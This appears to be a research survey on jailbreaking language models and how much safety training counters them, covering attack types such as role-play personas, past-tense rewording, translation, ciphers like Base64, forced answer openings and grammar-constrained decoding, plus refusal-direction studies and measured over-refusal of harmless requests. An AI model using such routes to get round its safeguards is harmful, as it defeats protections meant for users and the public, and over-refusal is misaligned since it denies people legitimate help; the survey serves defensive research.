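Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that scale alone would fix neither type of jailbreak. They attributed jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives to the training objective rather than to the amount of data or the size of the model. They say OpenAI based GPT-4's training on InstructGPT's objective, which balances safety against staying close to the earlier model and predicting pretraining text. They suggested that a full solution might require building human values into pretraining.

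The log-odds formula supports part of this argument, since the reference term remains as models grow. But the formula also implies that a large enough gap can outweigh any finite reference odds, so a conflict in the objective makes refusal harder to teach but not impossible.

The results in *Jailbroken* fit the weaker conclusion. One popular role-play prompt got harmful answers to 97% of the test prompts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% from GPT-4. Forbidding long words, which makes the usual formal refusal awkward to write, succeeded on 69% and 22%, respectively. GPT-4 had also received more safety training, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, refused every harmful request in a role-play prompt, but it also refused a harmless request placed in the same prompts.

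Wei and colleagues argue that a model's abilities generalize further than its safety training, a problem they call mismatched generalization. Their main example was the Base64 attack, which worked far better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The smaller model also failed on a harmless request in Base64, which is good evidence that it couldn't read the encoding, rather than that it was being cautious. When GPT-4 was tested with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, 62% of its responses were unclear, but Wei and colleagues predicted that a later model might be able to follow such instructions. Every new ability of this kind adds a form of input that safety training has to cover, and attackers can combine these forms.

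They concluded from this that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter built on a weaker model can't flag a request it is unable to decode.

This is a convincing case that scale alone isn't enough, but it's less clear whether scale makes mismatched generalization worse. A more capable model might represent a decoded request much like a plain one, in which case training on plain requests would carry over further as models improved. We can't tell which effect is stronger by comparing two OpenAI models that differ in training as well as size.

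### What the impossibility results prove

Two theoretical papers make a more general claim, which is that the usual kinds of training can't rule out jailbreaks at all.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$, with weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved component $P_+$. A prompt changes the balance between them. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a prompt $s$ are

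$$\log\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid s)}{P(\text{good}\mid s)}=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

An attacker can write sentences that are typical of the bad component. The main assumption is that each such sentence adds, on average, more than a fixed amount $d$ to the last term. About $\ln(1/\alpha)/d$ sentences are then enough to make the two components equally likely. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $d$ is 1, that is about 14 sentences. Training that makes bad behavior a thousand times rarer raises the number only to about 21.

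The same reasoning leads to the theorem that, under these assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behavior that training has left with a nonzero probability. Wolf and colleagues also prove that picking the best of several answers doesn't guarantee safety. If one assumes a limit on how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence, a protective instruction at the start of the prompt doesn't guarantee safety either, and an attacker can also spread the prompt over a conversation.

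The theory's weak point is its assumption that each bad sentence adds a fixed amount of evidence, $d$. The hundredth bad sentence would have to carry as much evidence as the first, and a real network would have to weigh evidence like an ideal mixture, when safety training might instead teach it to treat a run of bad text as a reason to refuse. Experiments on Meta's LLaMA models did find that prompts moved the model towards a bad component, and many-shot jailbreaking grows more effective with more examples, which is at least compatible with the theory. Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that RLHF raises $d$ for undesired behavior. If so, safety training would make that behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from other behavior, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs. Length also matters in the theory of optimized strings, but there the question is how long the strings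 used in training need to be.

The theorem in *Mission Impossible* takes a different approach. Su and colleagues split each prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous task, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the model's total probability of a harmful answer reaches a threshold $p$, which should be small because an attacker who tries about $1/p$ times can expect to get one. If the attacker can shift the model's distribution over answers by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ towards the harmful region, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least

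$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity $a_\epsilon$ grows with the attacker's reach and with the number of possible harmful answers compared with safe ones. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how heavily training has concentrated the model in the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach.

The theorem's result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that training leaves many harmful answers possible, which is plausible because training penalizes drift. The second, which the theorem doesn't justify, is that the attacker can move the distribution by $\epsilon$. If training concentrates the model far inside the safe region, $\gamma_s$ becomes large and the guaranteed probability can fall to zero or below, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

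Both results give good reason to expect that some jailbreak exists for any imperfectly trained model, but they reveal very little about how types differ. In the mixture theory, only the amount of evidence a prompt supplies matters, whether it comes from a persona or from many examples. In the other theory, only the distance moved matters, and a cipher fits awkwardly because it rewrites the concept itself. Neither result gives the number of training examples needed to bring a particular attack below 5%.

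### What safety training changes in a small model

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied the effect on the network itself, using an artificial language they fully controlled. Each input has two task symbols and a string of 15 to 25 text symbols. A task symbol stands for a fixed way of replacing each text symbol with another, and the correct output applies both replacements in turn. A grammar, which is a branching set of rules, generates the text. Some branches are mostly safe and others mostly unsafe. Whether a task is safe depends on the text, just as the safety of a request to design something depends on whether it is a bicycle or a bomb.

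Jain and colleagues trained a model of about three million parameters on this language. They then trained it to output a null symbol, which represents a refusal, whenever the combination of tasks and text was unsafe.

Two of the attacks imitate competing objectives. The mixed-task attack pairs a safe task symbol with an unsafe one. The mixed-text attack generates text from a point above both the safe and unsafe branches, so that safe and unsafe material can appear together. The researchers imitated mismatched generalization by leaving two of the 12 task symbols out of safety fine-tuning. Each had the same function as a symbol included in the safety data, much as a request can mean the same thing in two languages.

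The study compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning directly lowers the probability of the harmful output while raising that of the preferred one. The scores below show how accurately the model carried out unsafe requests, in percent, so lower is safer.

| Training method | Learning rate | No attack | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
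| Unlearning | Medium | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning | Small | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| DPO | Medium | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO | Small | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Supervised | Medium | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised | Small | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |

All six models kept at least 98.6% accuracy on safe inputs and at least 99.6% accuracy at producing the null symbol on unsafe ones. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the "no attack" column, because the two accuracies on plain unsafe inputs add up to more than 100%. The scores are therefore better read as a ranking than as success rates for whole requests.

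How the attacks rank has little to do with their type. Under DPO at the medium learning rate, the strongest attack (97.2%) and the weakest (31.5%) were both forms of competing objectives. Mismatched generalization was almost as strong as the strongest attack.

The learning rates also provide a rough test of the log-odds formula, which predicts that stronger training will help against competing objectives but do little for a form the training does not cover. The results only partly match this prediction. Raising DPO's learning rate cut the mixed-task score from 56.1% to 31.5%, while the score for the unfamiliar symbol rose slightly, from 93.6% to 96.1%, both consistent with the formula. But the mixed-text score also rose, from 93.5% to 97.2%, although that attack is supposed to represent competing objectives. Unlearning shows the same pattern.

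Mixed text may be harder to defend against because the safety data took its text from one kind of branch at a time, so the model never practiced refusing a mixture. Mixed tasks were also new, but they included a task symbol that the model had already learned to treat as unsafe in that context, which may be why some protection carried over. If this is right, the safety data's coverage is a better guide to difficulty than the name of the attack. The experiment can't show how much training each attack would require, though, because Jain and colleagues didn't train the model on any of them.

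Their analysis of the weights helps explain these scores. Let $W$ be a layer's weights before safety fine-tuning and $W+\Delta W$ its weights afterwards. In the last layers, the output of $\Delta W$ lay mostly in directions that $W$ hardly used. $\Delta W$ strongly affected activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) when the input was unsafe, but barely affected them when it was safe. This small change left the model's existing abilities in place. Attacks succeeded when their activations resembled those of safe inputs, because $\Delta W$ then barely affected them.

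Jain and colleagues also scaled up the change, replacing $W+\Delta W$ with $W+c\,\Delta W$, where $c > 1$. This made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. Like a smaller β, a larger $c$ can only strengthen an existing response.

Some of the resemblance between successful attacks and safe inputs is unsurprising. The analysis left out failed attacks, so the model was carrying out the request in both cases, and its later layers would reflect that. The measurements of $\Delta W$ are more persuasive because they come from the last text symbol, before the output starts. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also separated safe from unsafe instructions, but that comparison was between base and chat models, which differ in instruction tuning as well as safety training.

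### One refusal mechanism or several?

In the small model, unsafe inputs came to vary mainly along a single direction, which accounted for about 62% of their variance, compared with 12% for safe inputs. Real chat models have something similar. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarizes the best-known result, which Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They took a model's average activation on harmful prompts and subtracted its average on harmless ones:

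$$v=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token in a chosen layer. In 13 open chat models, adding this refusal direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones while leaving their general abilities intact.

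If every jailbreak works by suppressing the same refusal direction in a model's activations, training against one type should protect against the rest. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that activations on jailbreak prompts did align less with the refusal direction. However, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identified a second direction for harmfulness. Pushing activations along it can lead a model to treat a harmless request as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request.

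*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) provides the main evidence for a shared mechanism. For each type of jailbreak, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed the average difference between a model's activations on requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it. In four open models with fairly weak protection, these jailbreak vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

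The researchers then subtracted jailbreak vectors, including vectors derived from other types of jailbreak, while the model was answering attacks that had previously succeeded. Between 0.1% and 4.5% of the attacks still worked, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 71% when a random vector of the same size was subtracted. Even the vector derived from an optimized string of gibberish stopped attacks written in ordinary language.

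Much of the effect of subtracting the vectors came from restoring the model's representation of the request as harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors before subtracting them, the share of attacks that still worked rose to between 30% and 48% on three of the models. On the fourth, MPT 7B, it rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so something else must explain the effect there. The attacks that suppressed this representation most were not the most successful.

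The evidence is strong for the attacks tested, but these did not include Base64 or ROT13, two of the clearest cases of mismatched generalization. The steering test also used only harmful requests, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have passed. That is a real concern for Qwen 14B, the model with the lowest remaining attack success rate, because subtracting vectors lowered its MMLU score by up to 16 points.

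Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes (small classifiers) to predict, from a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. When the researchers held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, average accuracy dropped to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, often no better than guessing. It stayed at 74% or more only on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. The researchers took this to mean that different attacks exploit different features.

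The features that Kirch and colleagues' probes found do affect behavior. Using the probes to adjust activations cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8%, while a single pass of supervised safety fine-tuning cut it to 11.8%. But a probe's poor accuracy on a new attack is weaker evidence than it looks that the attack works through a separate mechanism. A probe uses a cut-off to separate predicted successes from predicted failures, and an unfamiliar attack may shift all the activations to one side of it. The probe would then score badly even if it ranked successful attempts above failed ones. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes can't detect.

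The two findings are compatible if attacks reach the same final step in different ways. Ball and colleagues changed activations throughout the answer and checked whether refusal returned, which mostly tests the final step. Kirch and colleagues checked whether the prompt's activations are similar across attacks, which mostly tests how attacks reach that step.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured three attacks along the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and found that each had a different effect. A persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal intact, and disguising the request in computer code suppressed both. The PAIR result agrees with the expert's reading in *NeuroBreak* that rewritten requests work through a separate mechanism.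 It is also hard to reconcile with any theory in which the refusal direction alone determines whether the model refuses, because the model still answered while the refusal signal was active.

Two other studies suggest what happens when the model does register the harm. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones, with and without a role-play setting. In successful attacks, the model's activations still differed strongly between harmful and harmless requests at the request itself, but the difference weakened at the tokens that introduce the answer. Reversing selected changes at those later tokens restored refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that support safety compete with others that support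 continuing the text, which is close to a literal case of competing objectives.

The role-play result may also explain some of the harmfulness suppression that Ball and colleagues saw. They mainly measured harmfulness at the end of the whole instruction, which for many jailbreaks comes well after the harmful request. Chowdhury and colleagues measured it separately at the request tokens and found that the signal was still there. When Ball and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt to build the harmfulness direction, the suppression was indeed weaker in most models.

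For training, the difference between routes matters more than the final step they share. If a persona prompt leaves the harmfulness signal intact, training only has to connect that signal to refusal, and that connection could also protect against other attacks that leave the signal intact. If a disguise removes the signal, the model has to learn either to recognize harm in that form first or to detect it later. Chua and colleagues found that the signal often returned once the model began answering, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code disguise. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to link the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the answer, which cut its average attack success rate (ASR) over four attacks by a factor of 4.67 without increasing over-refusal.

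Researchers could test this directly by running both kinds of analysis on the same models and attacks, including Base64 and other ciphers. They would score probes by how well they rank attempts and check that subtracting a jailbreak vector doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests. If subtracting vectors from persona prompts also stopped cipher attacks, the two types would share a final step that training could target. If it didn't, developers would probably have to train against each type separately.

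## How much training stops attacks that put a request in an unfamiliar form?

The most direct way to stop attacks that use an unfamiliar form is to train the model on examples of that form. Researchers have tried this with reworded, translated and encoded requests, and have begun to build training data for code.

### A change of tense

The mildest change of form rewords a request but keeps it in plain English. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with 20 attempts at each. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the 20 answers harmful. GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. Even for R2D2, a model adversarially trained against optimized strings, the ASR rose from 23% to 98%.

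A single attempt on GPT-4o worked for 57% of the requests, so the 12% that still failed after 20 attempts must fail under nearly every rewording. The attack was generally weaker on harassment, disinformation and adult content, probably because requests on these topics contain words that make the harm easy to recognize.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to remove the weakness from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, about eight for each, all answered with the same short refusal. They tested the model on past-tense versions of the other 50 requests. They also added ordinary conversations to the training data to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

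The number of refusals stayed at 394. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, so the share of refusals ranged from 2% to 30%. The conversation counts below are calculated from those shares.

| Refusals as share of training data | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | ASR over 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
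| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, but they also made the model refuse many harmless requests. If a developer caps over-refusal at 10%, only the 2% mix qualifies, and it leaves the ASR at 24%. If the developer accepts over-refusal of 25%, the 5% mix would be enough.

A mix between 2% and 5% might come closer to meeting both conditions, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. They note that the 2% mix already compares well with Llama 3 8B, which had an ASR of 27% and refused 19% of the harmless requests.

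Each of the 50 test requests counts for two percentage points, so the results of 0%, 2% and 0% are effectively the same. The starting rate of 74% seems to come from all 100 requests, because a second judge put it at 47%, and 50 requests can only give even percentages. The size of the fall is therefore approximate.

A larger gap is that the experiment never varied the number of refusals, so we don't know whether 50 rewordings would have worked as well as 394. Only the 2% mix kept over-refusal low, and its extra ordinary data made it about 15 times as large as the 30% mix.

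### Unfamiliar wording or an innocent frame?

The past-tense attack may not be purely a case of mismatched generalization. A question about how people used to do something can look like a history question, and most history questions are harmless. The model might recognize the topic and still judge the request to be innocent.

Some of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own results suggest that past-tense requests succeed more because models misjudge intent than because they fail to understand the form. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than using the past tense, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before answering, often noted in their reasoning that a past-tense request might be harmful, then answered because it was about history.

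Andriushchenko and Flammarion leave both explanations open. Safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the past as more benign. They still classify the attack as mismatched generalization and say that their fine-tuning experiment confirms this. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because training on examples of the attack could stop it under either explanation.

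*How I Aligned Your Model* included two ordinary paraphrases of each translated prompt template. On one set of prompts, the paraphrases raised the ASR of all seven models, but by at most 3.7 points. On another set, they did not raise it consistently. New wording alone seems to raise ASR little, which makes the historical frame a more plausible explanation for jumps of 50 points or more, although those jumps came from different models and prompts.

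The training needed depends on why models answer these requests. If they answer because history questions are usually innocent, training has to teach them to tell a real history question from a disguised request. The over-refusal test apparently contained harmless requests in their usual wording but no harmless questions about the past, so it could have missed a model that refuses such questions.

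### English training in other languages

A model often needs no training examples in a new language to refuse translated requests, even though translation alters a request more than a change of tense does, replacing every word and often the script. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier work in which preference training in English carried over to other languages. They suggest that a model represents a request similarly in different languages but has to represent the past and the present differently.

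In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this by training two Llama 3.1 models with DPO on pairs of refusals and harmful answers. They evaluated the models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. Other developers had removed the refusal direction from both models before this training.

| DPO training data | Pairs | 8B model, average ASR | 70B model, average ASR | 70B model, Slovenian |
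|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 19.8% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| Eleven languages without English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

On the smaller model, 2,889 English pairs did about as well as twelve times as much data in twelve languages. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' results, the balanced data was clearly the best of the four training sets on the larger model but the worst on the smaller one, although they describe it as best for both.

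The Slovenian results suggest that the language of the training data mattered as well as the volume. Six times as much data in widely used languages cut the rate from 19.8% to 11.1%, while the two sets that included Slovenian cut it to 4.2% and 1.5%. But those two sets were also the largest, so a cleaner test would have kept the number of pairs fixed.

A model that has never learned to refuse would probably need more than 2,889 pairs. Meta had given the original Llama models safety training, and removing a refusal direction may leave a model's ability to recognize harm intact. DPO may then only have had to reconnect that ability to refusal. English-only training also made the smaller model answer far less often in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

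How well English-only training protects against harmful prompts in other languages depends on the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small fraction of weights that they had linked to refusal, then tested the models on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. After English-only training, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 3.9% for Gemma 2 9B and 23.4% for Qwen3 8B. Adding translated prompts and answers to the training data lowered these rates to 2.3% and 8.3%.

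Protection carries over less well in the other direction. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model on one language at a time. Training on English left an ASR of 6.2% in Latvian, while training on Latvian left 35.0% in English.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry inside models. Refusal directions computed from languages with good or partial safety alignment also controlled refusal in many other languages. Directions from languages with very poor alignment did not reliably control refusal in any language. The study also found that similar geometry did not reliably predict whether a direction would work in another language, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation from shared representations can be only partial.

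### Where protection stops

The European languages in the Llama experiment all have a fair amount of text online. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes languages with much less. The researchers trained models on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. The table gives MultiJail results for Llama 3 8B.

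| Language | In the training data? | ASR before | After DPO | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Italian | No | 22.5% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 53.3% | 4.1% |

DPO protected well against attacks in Italian, Korean and even Javanese, although the training data had no examples in those languages. It mostly failed in Swahili, and on a second set of requests the attack success rate there rose slightly, from 65.2% to 68.2%. Training on examples in a language didn't guarantee protection either, since the rate in Arabic barely changed.

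Qin and colleagues count unintelligible answers as successful attacks. This greatly inflates the Swahili figures for another of their models, Qwen3 8B, but they report that such answers were negligible for Llama 3.

The paper's own method, self-distillation, trains one copy of the model to match another copy's token probabilities. The copy being trained receives the request only in the target language. The other receives it in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English first. The method cut the Swahili rate to 4.1% with no Swahili in the training data. Self-distillation and DPO used the same four training languages, so missing Swahili examples alone can't explain DPO's failure in Swahili.

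Self-distillation also needs no written answers, whereas Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating DPO's paired answers at $1,200. But self-distillation does need good translations of the requests and a model that already refuses reliably in English.

### Training on 44 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a much larger effort, which starts from 2,000 harmful English requests and replaces the words that make each one harmful with labelled blanks. A language model translates each template and fills the blanks with harmful or harmless details, some specific to the local culture. This turns each request into many harmful prompts in 44 languages, along with harmless prompts with the same structure.

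For Apertus, a Swiss open model, the supervised stage used about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers and 1.85 million general instructions. The DPO stage that followed used about 58,000 pairs, only 5,088 of which involved harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, the supervised stage used a 400,000-example sample of the same mix, followed by their own DPO.

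The tests used 200 different harmful requests, translated into the training languages and 16 others.

| Model | Trained languages, before and after | Other languages, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

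On average, the languages left out of training ended up almost as well protected as those included, but there were a few failures. Apertus still gave harmful answers to 9.7% of the requests in Zulu, which was not in the training data, down from 12.4% before training. Olmo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, which was in the training data.

With over-refusal capped at 10%, Apertus and Llama both meet a 5% target on these averages, which no mix did in the past-tense experiment. This experiment also tests over-refusal more strictly, because its harmless prompts have the same form and language as the harmful ones. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true over-refusal rates may be lower than those in the table.

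The large supply of harmless prompts in matching forms probably explains the better trade-off. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics still fell, from 84.0% to 68.5%. The experiment had no smaller version for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the data was necessary.

### Ciphers and other encodings

Encodings separate form from meaning more completely than languages do, and there is less evidence on how to train against them. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on encoded attack prompts paired with refusals. The training used one encoding, and the test added three new ones.

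After one pass through the data, the success rate of attacks using the trained encoding had fallen from 75.8% to 13.4%, but attacks using new encodings still succeeded between 39% and 56% of the time. After two passes, almost every attack failed, but the share of harmless requests that the model accepted had fallen from 93.4% to 1.7%.

The two-pass result is little evidence of transfer, because a model can refuse everything without learning to read ciphers. The one-pass result is more informative but needs an adjustment, because acceptance of harmless requests had already dropped to 69.2%, or 74% of its original level. If the model had only become 26% less willing to answer any request, each attack's ASR would also have fallen to 74% of its starting value. The third column below gives this expected ASR for each attack.

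| Encoding | ASR before | Expected from general reluctance alone | ASR after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 75.8% | 56.2% | 13.4% |
| New, A | 69.8% | 51.7% | 39.1% |
| New, B | 75.0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| New, C | 68.6% | 50.8% | 55.8% |

This correction is crude because the harmless and harmful prompts had different judges. Still, it suggests that the model gained some real protection against two of the new encodings, though much less than against the trained one, and none against the third.

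Even that protection may have little to do with encodings. The attack also sets the request in a particular kind of story and includes an instruction to begin the reply agreeably, so it combines both types of jailbreak. All four versions presumably shared these features, and the model could have learned to refuse requests set in that kind of story. That would explain why it also came to refuse harmless prompts like the one given as an example, which is written in a similar style.

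*Harmful Prompt Laundering* concludes that the trade-off between stopping new attacks and staying helpful is unavoidable, but its experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The training data apparently consisted only of attacks and refusals, so nothing in it would have taught the model to keep answering harmless requests. In the past-tense experiment, over-refusal was also worst when ordinary conversations were scarcest in the training data. A fair test of encodings would add harmless requests in the same encoding, with helpful answers, to the training data. It would also use a plain cipher without the story.

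### When the grammar rules out a refusal

Code raises a different problem because the answer can be in an unfamiliar form. Software that reads a model's output often uses grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break given formatting rules. If the rules allow only computer code, the model can't write an ordinary refusal.

In the log-odds formula, this means the reference odds of a refusal are zero. Zero multiplied by any finite number is still zero, so no reward gap can make the model refuse, and no number of refusal examples will help while the rules are in force. The developer has to teach the model a different safe answer.

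*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) describes training data built for this purpose, on the grounds that existing safety datasets are not tailored to code. A language model expanded 744 requests for malicious code from a public safety dataset to 2,000. Each request comes with a refusal in words, a harmful program that the target model wrote under the grammar, and harmless code unrelated to the request. The harmless code presumably gives the model something safe to write when it can't refuse. The number of requests is modest, as in the past-tense and English-only experiments, but each one needs two kinds of safe answer.

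### Cheap to cover, but too many to list?

A common worry about mismatched generalization is that a developer can easily patch any one form but will never finish, because there are always more forms. The training experiments support part of this worry.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in a single unfamiliar form takes relatively few refusal examples. Stopping the past-tense attack took 394 examples and the English DPO runs took 2,889 pairs, compared with about 13,000 prompts in the supervised stage of InstructGPT alone. Keeping the model useful can take far more data. The past-tense experiment needed about 19,300 ordinary conversations to hold over-refusal at 6%, and the 44-language project had almost as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. A developer who trains against several forms needs harmless examples in each of them.

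Whether the list is too long depends on how much protection carries over. Training in some languages usually protects enough of the others that developers don't have to cover them all, although Swahili and Zulu show that this needs testing. There are also only a few thousand languages, and a model can hold a useful conversation in only a fraction of them.

Ciphers have no such limit. The letters of the English alphabet can be swapped for one another in 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways. The cipher doesn't need to have appeared in the model's pretraining data, since Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that newer frontier models can learn an invented cipher from the prompt itself. Attackers can also combine forms, and ten forms applied two at a time, in either order, make another 90.

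These counts would matter less if training on a handful of ciphers taught a model to judge the decoded request. The experiment in *Harmful Prompt Laundering* used only one encoding, so it can't show whether training on more would generalize to new ones. Researchers could test this by training separate models on one, two, four and eight ciphers, always with matching harmless requests, and trying each model on a cipher left out of training. Qin and colleagues' method might also help, with the teacher given the plain request and the student only the encoded one.

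Another option is to change the form of the input instead of training the model on more forms. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) treat many jailbreaks as failures of the model to respond consistently to inputs with the same meaning. They propose a guardrail that rewrites each input into a structure that is easier to assess for safety, and report that it significantly improved refusal of harmful inputs without making models over-refuse harmless ones.

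A guardrail like this could replace many training sets with one rewriting step. But it must be able to interpret every form that the main model can, including newly invented ciphers. Wei and colleagues set the same requirement for safety mechanisms in 2023. The guardrail would also add a model call to every request, including harmless ones.

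## How much training stops attacks that set the model's goals against each other?

Most attacks of this type are in plain language, so the model can read them easily. Training has to make it refuse even when an instruction, an assigned character or the opening of its own answer pushes it towards complying.

### Role play and Claude v1.3

The earliest evidence comes from Claude v1.3, which Anthropic announced in April 2023. Wei and colleagues tested it and GPT-4 on four role-play prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks. They put 32 harmful requests into each prompt, along with one harmless question about a mythical creature.

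| Character in the prompt | GPT-4 ASR | Claude v1.3 ASR | Did Claude answer the harmless question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral adviser | 75% | 0% | No |
| Version of the model without a content policy | 53% | 0% | Yes |
| The same, after a complaint about the rules | 50% | 9% | Yes |
| Unethical confidant | 0% | 0% | No |

The paper's text reports a 0% success rate for every role-play attack on Claude, but its tables show one variant worked on three requests. GPT-4 answered a harmless question in all four prompts. Claude refused it in the two prompts that describe the character as immoral or unethical, so it may have been reacting to the character rather than the request. But one question per prompt is too few to estimate an over-refusal rate.

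Wei and colleagues inferred from Anthropic's public documents that the company had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. The training data was not public, so we don't know how many examples it contained, and the researchers had no version of Claude without that training for comparison. All four prompts also dictate how the answer should begin. Claude never gave in to that kind of instruction alone, so training against it might explain the results equally well.

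The training, whatever it was, gave only narrow protection. An injected opening worked on 0% of the requests, rules against refusing on 16% and Base64 on 38%, but a prompt that combined all three worked on 66%.

### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why forced openings are so effective. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that token:

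$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. The model then appears safe, but if something else supplies the first token, it continues much as it would have without safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Starting the base model's answers with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already finish a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by teaching the model to start one.

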